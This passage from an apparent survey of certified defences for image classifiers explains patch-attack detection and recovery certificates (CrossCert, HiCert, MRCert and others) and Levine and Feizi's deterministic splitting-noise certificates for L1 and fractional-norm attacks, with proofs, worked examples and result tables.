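PatchCensor and ViP returned to the plain agreement rule and changed the network, PatchCensor to a standard vision transformer and ViP to a masked autoencoder (MAE). The table shows published ImageNet results for patches covering 2% of the image.

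| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (detection) |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 62.9% | 39.0% |
| ScaleCert | 58.5% | 55.4% |
| PatchCensor | 81.8% | 69.4% |
| ViP | 83.7% | 74.6% |

Much of this progress comes from better networks. When Zhou and colleagues applied PatchGuard++'s threshold rule to an MAE and masked the pixels, certified accuracy at τ = 0.5 rose to 61.4%. The rule raised false alarms on 5.6% of correctly labeled images, about a third as many as the plain agreement rule. Raising τ to 0.9 reduced false alarms to 0.2%, but certified accuracy fell to 13.7%.

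PatchCensor and ViP also define detection differently, guaranteeing an alarm whenever a patch changes the network's label for the clean image, whether or not that label was right. The two definitions are the same for correctly labeled images. But if the network misreads a sign in a clean image and the alarm sounds, an attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label and silences the alarm. Under their weaker definition, this is not a failure.

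### Cross-checking two recovery defences

CrossCert runs two recovery defences, PatchCleanser and a vote over ablated images. It returns PatchCleanser's label and raises an alarm if the two defences' labels differ.

An image has a detection certificate if PatchCleanser certifies it, since no patch can then change the returned label. It also has one if the voting defence certifies it and both defences return the same label for the clean image. In that case no patch can change the voting defence's label, so any patch that changes PatchCleanser's label makes the two disagree.

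Zhou and colleagues extend this to some images that neither defence can certify alone. For each defence, they list every combination of patch position and wrong label that an attacker might achieve. If no combination appears on both lists, a single patch cannot make both defences output the same wrong label. A disagreement between the defences, or PatchCleanser's failure to settle on a label, then triggers the alarm. On ImageNet with 2% patches, the method raises certified accuracy for detection from 61.1% to 63.2%.

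That is lower than PatchCensor's or ViP's result, and running two defences is slow. But CrossCert can give a guarantee that the others cannot. If both defences certify the image and agree on its label, no patch can change the label or set off the alarm. Zhou and colleagues call such an image certifiably unwavering. For example, a person whose face is partly covered could pass an automatic passport gate without an attacker being able to force a manual check.

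With patches covering 2% of the image, 39.5% of ImageNet images are correctly labeled and certifiably unwavering. The voting defence limits this figure, because it certifies only 41.2% of the images by itself. Improving unwavering certificates therefore depends mainly on a stronger second defence.

The guarantee required a small change to PatchCleanser. In the original algorithm, an attacked image can reach the last step, which returns the majority label, whether or not the image is certified. CrossCert's version runs the second round on every masked copy, not only on those whose labels differ from the majority. It therefore always finds the copy in which a mask hides the patch, so a certified image never reaches the last step. CrossCert can then raise an alarm for any image that does.

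### Certifying images with disagreeing copies

The agreement rule cannot certify an image if any masked copy gets a wrong label. This excludes almost every misclassified image. Of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images, Zhou and colleagues found only one whose masked copies all had the right label. Their method, HiCert, can also certify images whose masked copies get wrong labels, as long as the network has low confidence in those labels.

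HiCert certifies a clean image if the model's confidence is below a threshold τ on every masked copy that it mislabels. HiCert flags an input if the model labels any masked copy differently from the unmasked image, or has confidence below τ on any masked copy.

The proof again uses the mask C that hides the patch. The copy under C is the same for the clean and the attacked image, so its label and confidence cannot change. Suppose the attacked image gets a wrong label. There are two cases:

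- The copy under C has the right label. It disagrees with the attacked image, so the alarm sounds.
- The copy under C has a wrong label. Its confidence must then be below τ, so the alarm sounds even if the attacker has made all the labels agree.

PatchGuard++ ignores disagreement when the network's confidence is low, while HiCert treats low confidence as a reason to raise an alarm. The table compares the rules on ImageNet with the same MAE and 2% patches. The last column gives the share of misclassified clean images that pass without an alarm.

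| Rule | Certified accuracy | False alarms | Errors without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 80.3% |
| Agreement rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.3% |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that HiCert reduces the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points, but it does so at τ = 0.9, where more than four in five correctly labeled clean images set off the alarm. At τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image but raise the alarm on every input, making the guarantee valid but useless. Certified accuracy for detection therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

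A stricter measure counts only images that are correctly labeled, have a certificate and cause no alarm. On this measure, the agreement rule scores 69.3%, while HiCert scores 61.4% at τ = 0.5 and 42.4% at τ = 0.8. HiCert prevents attackers from turning doubtful images into silent errors, but it doesn't increase the number of images that a system can process automatically. This protection may be worth the additional alarms at a checkpoint with enough inspectors.

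In one ImageNet test against an actual attack, HiCert with τ = 0.8 also did better than the agreement rule. It caught every harmful patch that the attack produced for 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for the agreement rule. The images HiCert still fails to certify at τ = 0.9 often contain two objects of different classes. When a mask covers one object, the network predicts the other's class with high confidence.

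### When the image may already contain a patch

All of these detection certificates start from a clean image with a known label, but a deployed system receives an unlabeled image that may already contain a patch. If the system raises no alarm, either the predicted label is right or the clean original had no certificate. The user cannot tell which, because checking the certificate would require the original.

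Similarly, PatchCleanser can recover the right label from a patched image but cannot certify it if the predictions on the masked copies differ. Even if the defense were designed for two patches, the attacker's and a hypothetical second one, the certificate would still require the predictions on all masked copies of the received image to match.

MRCert solves this by using different numbers of masks for different inputs. Zhou and colleagues define the returned label in four steps:

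1. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked input, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return its label.
3. If there is none, look for two masks whose joint label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
4. If this fails too, return the network's label for the unmasked input.

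Clean images should stop at step 1 and images with one patch at step 2. Step 3 handles a second patch, which matters only for the proof. The received image has a certificate if it contains a mask A whose label, say "dog", stays the same under any three further masks. (An input that stops at step 1 can also qualify if every combination of three masks gives the same label as the unmasked input.)

To see why the condition involving A is enough, take any image that differs from the received one by a single patch, and let B be a mask that hides the difference. With A and B in place, the two images are identical, so this copy has the label "dog" and keeps it under any two further masks. MRCert must then return "dog" for the other image as well:

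- At step 1, all pairs of masks agree, and the pair A and B gives "dog".
- At step 2, the label of the chosen mask must survive adding A and B, and the resulting copy has the label "dog".
- At step 3, the same argument applies to the chosen pair of masks.

MRCert never reaches step 4, because A and B pass the test in step 3. As with voting, the proof for an image with one patch also covers its clean original, so MRCert returns the same label for both.

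Zhou and colleagues credit the idea of a certificate for possibly patched inputs to Yatsura and colleagues (2023), and call a clean image round-trip certified if it and all its patched versions have certificates. For MRCert, this holds if every combination of four masks gives the same label, which is PatchCleanser's condition for two patches. The table gives results on clean ImageNet images.

| Method and patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
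|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 16 by 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE, 16 by 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert, 16 by 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Voting, 32 by 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE, 32 by 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert, 32 by 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert avoids most of the loss of clean accuracy that voting causes, but it certifies fewer clean images than PatchCURE because it requires the right label under more masks. The difference is 6 percentage points for the smaller patch and 14 for the larger one. For 32-by-32 patches, about one image in six keeps its certificate under every possible attack.

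Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with one 32-by-32 patch each. The undefended network misclassified all 500, while MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 24.8%. The round-trip figure in the table is lower, at 15.6%, because it counts only images that keep their certificate against every patch. Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, about as long as several earlier defences take.

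### Several labels, objects or pixels

Many vision systems return more than one answer per image. A patch may corrupt only some of these answers, so researchers certify each one separately and count how many are safe.

A multi-label classifier lists everything it recognizes in a picture. PatchDEMUX (2025) treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies a single-label defence such as PatchCleanser to each one. The usual measures are precision, the share of returned labels that are correct, and recall, the share of correct labels that are returned. Certified precision and recall are the values these measures would take if the attacker reversed every answer without a certificate.

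Suppose a photo shows a person, a dog and a bicycle. The defence certifies "person" and "dog" but not "bicycle", and it cannot rule out that a patch adds "car" and "boat". In the worst case, it returns "person", "dog", "car" and "boat", so certified recall is 2/3 and certified precision is 2/4. These bounds are loose mainly because the defence treats each label separately. Hiding the bicycle and adding the boat may require patches in different places, in which case a single patch cannot do both. PatchDEMUX therefore offers a tighter calculation for attackers with only one patch.

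An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker defend against patches that make the detector miss an object. DetectorGuard checks each part of the image with a robust classifier and raises an alarm if it finds signs of an object where an ordinary detector has drawn no box. For a certified object, DetectorGuard is guaranteed to either detect it or raise an alarm. The defense lowers clean performance by less than 1%, but under attack it may raise an alarm instead of drawing a box.

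ObjectSeeker needs no alarm. It runs an ordinary detector on many masked copies of the image and combines the boxes. Choosing the masks does not require knowing the patch's size or shape. Clean performance drops by only about 1%. However, a box found in a masked copy may fit only the visible part of the object, so the certificate does not guarantee an accurate box. Neither certificate rules out a patch that makes the detector report objects that do not exist.

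A segmentation network assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel. Yatsura and colleagues make several copies of an image with different parts hidden, use a second network to fill in the gaps, and run an ordinary segmentation network on each completed copy. For detection, they apply the agreement rule to each pixel. For recovery, they give each pixel the class with the most votes.

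On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, they certified an average of 64% of pixels for detection against patches covering 1% of the image, and 48% for recovery against patches covering 0.5%. The main limitation is that the certified pixels need not form complete objects, so a certificate may cover most of the road in an image but not the pedestrian.

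## Splitting noise: an exact certificate for L1 attacks

The patch certificates rely on the attacker leaving most of the image unchanged. An L1 attacker may change every pixel slightly, so every window and every masked copy can contain altered pixels. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) addresses this by giving the base classifier only a coarse version of each pixel value. Most small changes disappear in the coarse version, and a fairly short list of such versions is enough to compute the vote exactly.

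### Uniform noise

The method developed from randomized smoothing with uniform noise, which adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to every pixel value. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) derived the certified radius for this noise, λ(2p − 1), where p is the vote share of the winning class. They presented it only as a warm-up example and called the radius inadequate because it cannot exceed λ.

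In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) found that uniform noise worked better in practice than the alternatives. They also gave a theoretical argument that the best noise to add against L1 attacks is spread over a cube, as uniform noise is. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise certified 59% of images at a radius of 1 and 18% at a radius of 4. The previous best method, which used Laplace noise, certified 39% and 3%.

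The guarantee comes from comparing two cubes. The noisy copies of an image x fill a cube with sides of length 2λ centred on x. The copies of an attacked image x′ fill an equal cube that has moved by δ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i. The cubes overlap in a box with sides 2λ − |δᵢ|, so the share of the first cube outside the overlap is

1 − ∏ (1 − |δᵢ| / (2λ))

The share of copies outside the overlap is at most ‖δ‖₁ / (2λ). For example, if λ is 0.5 and the attacker changes two values by 0.1 each, the share is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, just under the limit of 0.2. Copies inside the overlap are equally likely for both images, so only those outside it can make the scores differ. Each smoothed score therefore changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of L1 distance.

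The formula contains a product because the noise terms are independent, but their independence also makes it infeasible to count every noisy copy of an image. Even if each noise term could take only 255 values, a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 pixel values, would have 255³⁰⁷² noisy copies, a number with more than 7,000 digits.

### Cutting the range of each pixel value

Splitting noise adds nothing to the pixel values. Take the case where λ is at least 0.5. For each pixel value xᵢ, the procedure draws a cut sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2λ. A cut below 1 divides the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals, and the base classifier receives the midpoint of the interval that contains xᵢ. A cut at 1 or above leaves the range whole, so the base classifier receives 1/2. The number it receives is therefore

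- sᵢ / 2 if the cut is below 1 and xᵢ is at or below it,
- (1 + sᵢ) / 2 if xᵢ is above the cut,
- 1/2 if the cut is at 1 or above.

For example, a pixel value of 0.3 becomes 0.4 if the cut is at 0.8, and 0.6 if the cut is at 0.2. The midpoint identifies the interval, so a base classifier that receives 0.4 can determine only that the original value was between 0 and 0.8. With the cut at 0.8, a value of 0.7 also becomes 0.4, so an attacker who changes this pixel from 0.3 to 0.7 has no effect on this copy.

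A fraction 1/(2λ) of the cuts fall below 1. At λ = 0.5, every pixel value gets a cut below 1, while at λ = 2, three quarters of the values in a typical copy are replaced by 1/2.

For λ below 0.5, the procedure repeats the cut at intervals of 2λ. If λ is 0.2 and the first cut is at 0.3, the next is at 0.7. A pixel value of 0.45 then becomes 0.5, the midpoint between the two cuts, and a value of 0.8 becomes 0.85. Narrower intervals give the base classifier more information about the image, but they also let more of the attacker's changes reach it.

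### Why the cuts need not be independent

To prove the guarantee, compare x with an attacked image x′ and use the same cuts for both. The base classifier receives different numbers for pixel value i only if a cut falls between xᵢ and x′ᵢ. When λ is at least 0.5, the cut is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2λ, so this happens with probability

|δᵢ| / (2λ)

For smaller λ, the cuts are 2λ apart and the position of the first is random, so a stretch of length |δᵢ| < 2λ contains a cut with the same probability, |δᵢ|/(2λ). The claimed bound holds trivially for attacks with a total size of 2λ or more, because it is then at least 1 and a score can't change by more than 1.

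Next, consider the probability that at least one pixel value comes out differently. It is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a fact that mathematicians call the union bound:

Σ |δᵢ| / (2λ) = ‖δ‖₁ / (2λ)

If every value comes out the same for both images, the base classifier gives them the same scores. Otherwise each score, which lies between 0 and 1, can change by at most 1. The average score for a class therefore changes by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), the same limit as for uniform noise. By the margin rule, a gap of d between the two highest average scores gives a certified radius of λd.

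The union bound holds however the cuts depend on one another, so the proof requires only that each cut is individually uniform. Suppose two pixel values have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 of coming out differently. The probability that at least one does is 0.28 if the cuts are independent, 0.2 if the first change never happens without the second, and 0.3, the maximum, if the two never happen together.

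The argument suits the L1 norm because the probability that a change is visible is proportional to its size, so the sum of these probabilities is proportional to the L1 distance. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) addresses norms with p below 1.

Levine and Feizi also show that no smaller limit on the sensitivity would hold for every base classifier. One example, for λ of at least 0.5, is a base classifier that outputs 1 if the first number it receives is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If the first pixel is black, its score is 0. If the attacker turns the pixel white, at an L1 cost of 1, the score rises to 1/(2λ), the most the limit permits. For a particular choice of cuts, however, the certified radius λd can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest successful attack.

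### One moving cut

Now suppose all pixel values lie on the grid 0, 1/q, 2/q, ..., 1. An ordinary image file has 256 levels, so q is 255. Levine and Feizi place the cuts halfway between levels, at 1/(2q), 3/(2q), ..., 2λ − 1/(2q). They first round λ down slightly so that the number of cut positions, 2λq, is a whole number. For λ of at least 0.5, two values that are k levels apart have exactly k cut positions between them. The share of positions that separate them is therefore k/(2λq) = |δᵢ|/(2λ), so the proof carries over. A similar count works for smaller λ.

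Independent cuts would still require (2λq)ⁿ runs for an image with n pixel values. Since the proof allows the cuts to depend on one another, a single moving cut can control all of them:

1. Before training, choose a fixed offset vᵢ for each pixel value with a pseudorandom number generator, and record its seed.
2. For each image to be classified, set a base cut s to each of the 2λq positions in turn.
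3. Place the cut for pixel value i at (s + vᵢ) mod 2λ, so that a cut pushed past 2λ starts again from 0, and run the base classifier on the resulting copy.
4. Average the results over all the copies, return the class with the highest average, and certify a radius of λd.

As the base cut moves through its positions, the cut for each pixel value also visits every position exactly once. Each cut is therefore uniformly distributed on its own, although any one of them determines all the others.

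With λ = 0.5, the procedure runs the network 255 times. In the experiments, the number of runs ranges from 132 to 3,091, depending on λ, whereas Yang and colleagues' certificates use 100,000 noisy copies.

A pseudorandom generator chooses the offsets, but they introduce no failure probability because they stay the same for every image and the guarantee holds for any choice of offsets, even if the attacker knows them. The choice also has little effect on accuracy. When Levine and Feizi repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with three different seeds, the best certified accuracies at each radius differed by at most 0.65 percentage points. They trained the network on the same offsets it would use later and drew a new base cut at random each time it processed a training image.

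If each copy casts one vote, the counting rule for column smoothing applies here, because an attack that changes pixel values by a total of k levels can affect at most k of the 2λq votes. With λ = 0.5 and a vote of 205 to 50, the lead is 155, so no attack of up to 77 levels, an L1 distance of about 0.3, can change the prediction.

#### Why the offsets differ between pixels

The proof would also allow the same cut for every pixel value, but this wastes most of the votes when λ is large. All the cuts would be at 1 or above for a share (2λ − 1)/(2λ) of the positions, and the network would then receive a uniformly grey picture whatever the image shows. At λ = 2 this accounts for three quarters of the votes, so the class that the network assigns to plain grey would win on every image.

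Even if the network gave all classes equal scores on grey, the certified radius λd could never exceed 1/2, because the remaining copies make up 1/(2λ) of the total and the gap d could be no larger than that. With different offsets, each copy hides some pixel values and gives some information about others.

At the highest noise level in the experiments, λ is about 6.06 and each copy has a real cut for only about 8% of the pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly 250 of the 3,072 values, and the network receives only whether each of these is above or below a known threshold. Levine and Feizi compare the number 1/2 to the code for hidden pixels in their earlier ablation work. Voting over these copies still labels 65.4% of the test images correctly.

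### A worked example with two pixels

For example, an image with two pixels and five brightness levels (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1) has q = 4. If 2λ = 5/4, the cut has five possible positions: 1/8, 3/8, 5/8, 7/8 and 9/8. A cut at 9/8 hides the pixel. The offset is 0 for the left pixel and 1/2 for the right.

The base classifier has to name the brighter pixel. It returns "left" if the left number it receives is larger, and "right" otherwise. The left pixel has brightness 3/4 and the right pixel 1/4. A complete count takes five runs:

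| Cut for left pixel | Left pixel becomes | Cut for right pixel | Right pixel becomes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9/16 | 5/8 | 5/16 | left |
| 3/8 | 11/16 | 7/8 | 7/16 | left |
| 5/8 | 13/16 | 9/8 | 1/2 | left |
| 7/8 | 7/16 | 1/8 | 9/16 | right |
| 9/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/16 | left |

"Left" wins by four votes to one, so the gap d is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5. With λ = 5/8, the certified radius is 5/8 × 3/5 = 3/8. Changes on this grid come in steps of 1/4, so the certificate covers every attack of one step.

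Suppose the attacker darkens the left pixel from 3/4 to 1/2. Only the cut at 5/8 lies between these levels, so only the third row can change. Its left number drops to 5/16 and its answer becomes "right", but "left" still wins by three votes to two. If the attacker also brightens the right pixel from 1/4 to 1/2, the last row changes too and "right" wins by three to two. Together, the two changes have an L1 size of 1/2, which is outside the certified radius.

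### Why the same trick fails for uniform noise

Uniform noise cannot be derandomized in the same way, by adding a single random number to all the pixel values. Levine and Feizi show this with an example that has two pixel values. Let λ be 0.5, so that a score should change by no more than the L1 distance. The base classifier outputs 1 if the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The example compares the images (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), which are an L1 distance of 0.4 apart.

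If the noise adds the same number to both values, their difference stays at 0.6 for the first image and 0.2 for the second. The average score is then 1 for the first image and 0 for the second, a change of 1 where the guarantee would allow only 0.4. With independent noise, the average scores are 0.68 and 0.32, and the change of 0.36 is within the limit.

Splitting noise that uses the same cut for both values also stays within the limit. The two images produce different copies only if the cut falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, which has a total probability of 0.4. Otherwise, each pixel value is on the same side of the cut in both images, so the copies are identical. The average scores are 0.6 and 0.2, a change of exactly 0.4.

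Adding the same noise to every pixel value moves an image along a diagonal line, and the lines of two nearby images may never meet. In that case the images have no noisy copies in common, but the guarantee requires many. Splitting noise creates shared copies by discarding information, even with a single cut. At λ = 0.5 with independent noise in every pixel value, additive noise and splitting noise produce the same copies apart from a change of scale. Levine and Feizi prove that the two methods do not match for any other joint distribution of the noise.

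### Values that carry no information

Splitting noise has another advantage over uniform noise, unrelated to exact counting. Suppose uniform noise has λ = 1.5, so that noisy pixel values range from −1.5 to 2.5. A noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely whether the original pixel was black, white or anything between. Two thirds of the noisy values fall in that range, and the network has to learn that they carry no information about the original pixel. At λ = 6.06, the range runs from about −5 to 6 and contains 92% of the values.

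Splitting noise hides a pixel value as often as additive noise does, but always replaces it with 1/2. When the value isn't hidden, both methods give the network the same information. For example, with λ = 1.5, a value of −0.9 under additive noise means the original was at most 0.6, because the noise can lower a value by no more than 1.5. Under splitting noise, a value of 0.3 also means the original was at most 0.6.

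A simple formula converts one kind of noise into the other, pixel by pixel, so a network could in principle learn it. Levine and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10 by placing a second network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier to restore the image. They trained the denoiser in three ways:

- to make a fixed classifier respond to the restored image as it does to the clean one,
- to reproduce the original pixel values as closely as possible,
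- to reproduce the pixel values, followed by joint training with a new classifier on noisy images.

At high noise levels, uniform noise still gave lower certified accuracy than splitting noise with independent cuts. Both methods estimated their votes from samples in this comparison, so exact counting cannot explain the gap. Levine and Feizi suggest that the denoiser may have had the same trouble with uniform noise as the classifier. Building the conversion formula into the network by hand would turn the method into splitting noise with independent cuts.

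### Certified accuracy

For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used the same network design and training settings as Yang and colleagues, and reproduced the uniform-noise results themselves. They tested 15 noise levels and report the best result for each radius, so the rows in the table come from different networks. Some networks also had stability training, which encourages similar outputs on clean and noisy versions of an image. Each entry gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

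| L1 radius | Uniform noise, stability training | Splitting noise, standard training | Splitting noise, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% (78.8%) | 72.3% (81.5%) | 71.2% (79.0%) |
| 1 | 60.4% (74.3%) | 63.1% (77.9%) | 61.0% (71.3%) |
| 2 | 47.1% (63.3%) | 51.3% (68.0%) | 49.4% (64.3%) |
| 3 | 38.6% (57.5%) | 42.7% (65.4%) | 42.7% (57.2%) |
| 4 | 27.1% (57.5%) | 33.6% (65.4%) | 36.5% (55.0%) |

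The advantage grows with the radius, from about 1 percentage point at 0.5 to more than 9 at 4. Part of it comes from knowing the vote shares exactly. With standard training, splitting noise beats the best uniform-noise result on both clean and certified accuracy at every radius. Adding stability training to splitting noise raises certified accuracy by 3 points at a radius of 4 but lowers clean accuracy by 10. Stability training always helped uniform noise, and nobody has explained why it helps splitting noise so much less.

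Splitting noise leads only narrowly at small radii. The reproduced figures for uniform noise differ from the published ones by up to 1.5 points, which is more than the difference between the methods at a radius of 0.5. With additional training images, Yang and colleagues reached 74% at that radius and 63% at a radius of 1. Levine and Feizi excluded such training from their comparison, so it is not known how much splitting noise would gain from it. At a radius of 4, splitting noise without additional images reaches 36.5%, compared with 33% for the best result with them.

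All these radii are small compared with the radius of 12 that Croce and Hein usually use for their attacks on CIFAR-10. A certified radius cannot exceed λ, and the largest λ in these experiments was about 6, so none of these networks could certify any image at 12.

For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested three noise levels on 500 images and published the results only as curves. Splitting noise certified more images than uniform noise in every setting. Stability training again worked less well for splitting noise, and at high noise levels it seemed to lower clean accuracy. The earlier uniform-noise results were already fairly good. With stability training, Yang and colleagues had certified 55% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1 and 39% at a radius of 4.

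At a radius of 4, that ImageNet figure is higher than the one for CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Image size is a likely reason. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a noisy copy keeps far more evidence about the object, while the attacker's budget stays the same.

#### Later L1 results

Other researchers have since reported larger L1 certificates. The radius λd does not depend on pixel brightness, although an attacker cannot brighten a pixel that is already white. In *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voracek and Hein (2023) use the requirement that attacked values stay between 0 and 1 to derive new formulas for randomized smoothing, and report significant improvements without changing the classifier or the noise.

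Lin and colleagues report much higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, 82.0% at a radius of 1 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. They compare these with results for uniform and Laplace noise, but not splitting noise. They also calculate the figures by replacing the network with a linear approximation near each image and working out the effect of the noise on that approximation, whereas the proof for splitting noise applies to the network itself. Unless a proof also limits the error of the approximation, the 76.1% is not comparable with the 42.7% in the table above.

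### The quantization assumption

The deterministic certificate covers only attacked images whose pixel values lie on the grid. Levine and Feizi consider this a mild restriction, since standard image files can store only the 256 levels. They repeat Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's argument that adversarial versions of such data must also lie on the grid, because otherwise nobody could save them or recognize them as valid data. The argument is convincing for a system that receives image files, because an attacker cannot submit a value between two levels.

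The two-pixel example shows how the certificate could otherwise fail. The original image was (3/4, 1/4), with a certified radius of 0.375. Suppose an attacker could submit (0.62, 0.38), a total change of 0.26. The left pixel falls just below the cut at 0.625, and the right pixel rises just above the cut at 0.375. The five copies are then the same as for the image (1/2, 1/2), so "right" wins and the certificate is false. Rounding the submitted values to the nearest level would not help, since both would become 1/2.

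If the original image lies on the grid, half the certified radius is safe against any attack, on or off the grid. The nearest cut is half a level away from each pixel value, so moving one value across k cuts requires a change of more than k − 1/2 levels. That is at least half the change that an attacker restricted to the grid would need. If the original is also off the grid, some of its values may lie so close to a cut that an arbitrarily small change can move them across it. A system that resizes photographs should therefore round the result to 256 levels before classifying it. The certificate then covers changes to the resized and rounded picture, not to the original file.

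The grid has uses beyond derandomization. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that floating-point rounding errors can produce false certificates in randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise. The paper's corrected procedure also relies on quantized input, so it takes almost no extra time for images.

Without a grid, the theorem about splitting noise still holds, and one moving cut can still determine all the others. But that cut has infinitely many possible positions, and each gives the network a different input because the midpoints move with the cut. The certificate would again have to rely on sampled positions and would have some probability of being wrong. A very fine grid makes the complete count slow because it takes 2λq runs per image. For data with 16 bits per value, such as some medical scans, q is 65,535, so even λ = 0.5 requires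 65,535 runs.

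## Other norms, and other ways to certify L1 robustness

Splitting noise suits the L1 norm because the chance that a cut separates two pixel values grows in proportion to their difference. Other measures of an attack's size need a different relationship. Levine and Feizi (2022) obtain one in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional l_p Threat Models* by varying the distance between cuts from one pixel value to the next. Their method covers a family of norms below L1, but not the widely used L2 norm.

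### Intervals of varying width

In the original method, neighbouring cuts are a fixed distance u = 2λ apart. The probability that two values differing by z fall into different intervals is z/u until z reaches u, and 1 after that. If u is itself random, the probability is an average of such curves, one for each possible width. The slope of this average falls as z passes each possible width and never increases, so the curve is concave.

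Levine and Feizi show that one can obtain any smooth, increasing, concave function g in this way, provided that g(0) = 0 and g(1) is at most 1. For each pixel value, the procedure draws the width as follows:

- Widths u between 0 and 1 have probability density −u·g″(u), which is never negative because g is concave.
- The width is exactly 1 with probability g′(1).
- With the remaining probability, 1 − g(1), the procedure hides the value.

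To check this, take two values that differ by z. Widths up to z always separate them, and a larger width u does so with probability z/u. The total chance of separation is therefore

∫₀ᶻ −u·g″(u) du + z · [ ∫ᶻ¹ −g″(u) du + g′(1) ]

The first integral equals g(z) − z·g′(z) and the bracket equals g′(z), so the sum is g(z). The rest of the proof works as it does for L1. By the union bound, the chance that the base classifier receives a different copy is at most the sum of g(|δᵢ|) over all pixel values, so no average score can change by more than this sum.

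A fractional norm, with p between 0 and 1, measures an attack by the sum Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ, raised to the power 1/p. It is not strictly a norm, because it violates the triangle inequality. At p = 1/2, changing a pixel value by its full range adds 1 to the sum, and changing it by 0.01 adds 0.1, ten times as much as under L1. Limiting this sum is a softer version of limiting the number of altered pixels, since small changes count for less than large ones. Nobody had used such attacks in practice when Levine and Feizi wrote, and they call their defence proactive.

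The matching function is g(z) = zᵖ/α, where a larger α hides more of the image. With p = 1/2 and α = 18, the procedure hides 17 out of 18 pixel values on average. Half of the others get a single random cut, and the other half get narrower intervals, with a median width of a quarter of the range. If d is the gap between the two highest average scores, the certified radius is

(αd/2)^(1/p)

With these settings, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 9² = 81.

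### Finding a list of equally likely cases

An exact certificate requires a finite list of copies. With a fixed width, every cut position is equally likely, so the list can be made by moving one cut through all the positions. When widths vary, the formula assigns the cases unequal probabilities, which a short list generally cannot match.

Giving all pixel values the same width in each copy, and weighting the copies accordingly, would put 17/18 of the weight on a completely hidden image at α = 18. Even at α = 1, this approach restricts the scores more than the fractional norm requires, and it certified fewer images in practice.

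Levine and Feizi instead fix a budget of B equally likely cases for each pixel value. On a grid with q steps, an interval width of j steps has j possible cut positions, and each of them gets the same whole number of cases, wⱼ. The widths together use Σ j·wⱼ cases, which must not exceed B, and the procedure hides the value in the rest. For every difference of k steps, the share of cases that separate the two values must satisfy

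(1/B) · [ Σ_{j≤k} j·wⱼ + k · Σ_{j>k} wⱼ ] ≤ g(k/q)

The guarantee needs only this inequality. If the left side falls short of g, the certificate is still exact, but the base classifier gets less information than it could. Choosing the whole numbers wⱼ to minimize the largest shortfall is an integer program.

For example, suppose a pixel has three levels (0, 1/2 and 1), with p = 1/2, α = 1 and ten cases. Ideally, neighbouring levels would be separated in 70.7% of cases, and black and white in all of them. The best list shows the exact level in four cases, puts a single cut between 0 and 1/2 in three, and puts it between 1/2 and 1 in three. This separates neighbouring levels in seven cases and black from white in all ten. Rounding the ideal probabilities down to whole cases would instead give four, two and two, which separates neighbouring levels in only six.

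For images with 256 levels, Levine and Feizi used 1,000 cases at α = 1 and found lists that stay within 0.02 of the ideal curve, each of which took about ten minutes to compute. For larger α they add hidden cases, for a total of 1,000α. At α = 18 the smoothed classifier runs the network 18,000 times per image, compared with 4,590 times for a fixed width at the same α. Each pixel value goes through the list in the same order but from its own fixed starting point.

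### Results for fractional norms

An L1 certificate already gives some protection against fractional attacks. Since no pixel value can change by more than 1, |δᵢ| is never larger than |δᵢ|ᵖ, so an L1 radius of r covers every attack for which Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ is at most r. At p = 1/2, this is a fractional radius of r² when r is at least 1. The table compares these converted certificates with the new ones on CIFAR-10 at p = 1/2, both with stability training. Each entry gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

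| Radius | Converted from L1 | Varying widths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.3% (55.4%) | 55.2% (69.9%) |
| 40 | 28.7% (50.1%) | 42.3% (60.4%) |
| 60 | 20.8% (50.1%) | 34.4% (60.4%) |
| 80 | 7.0% (50.1%) | 16.3% (60.4%) |

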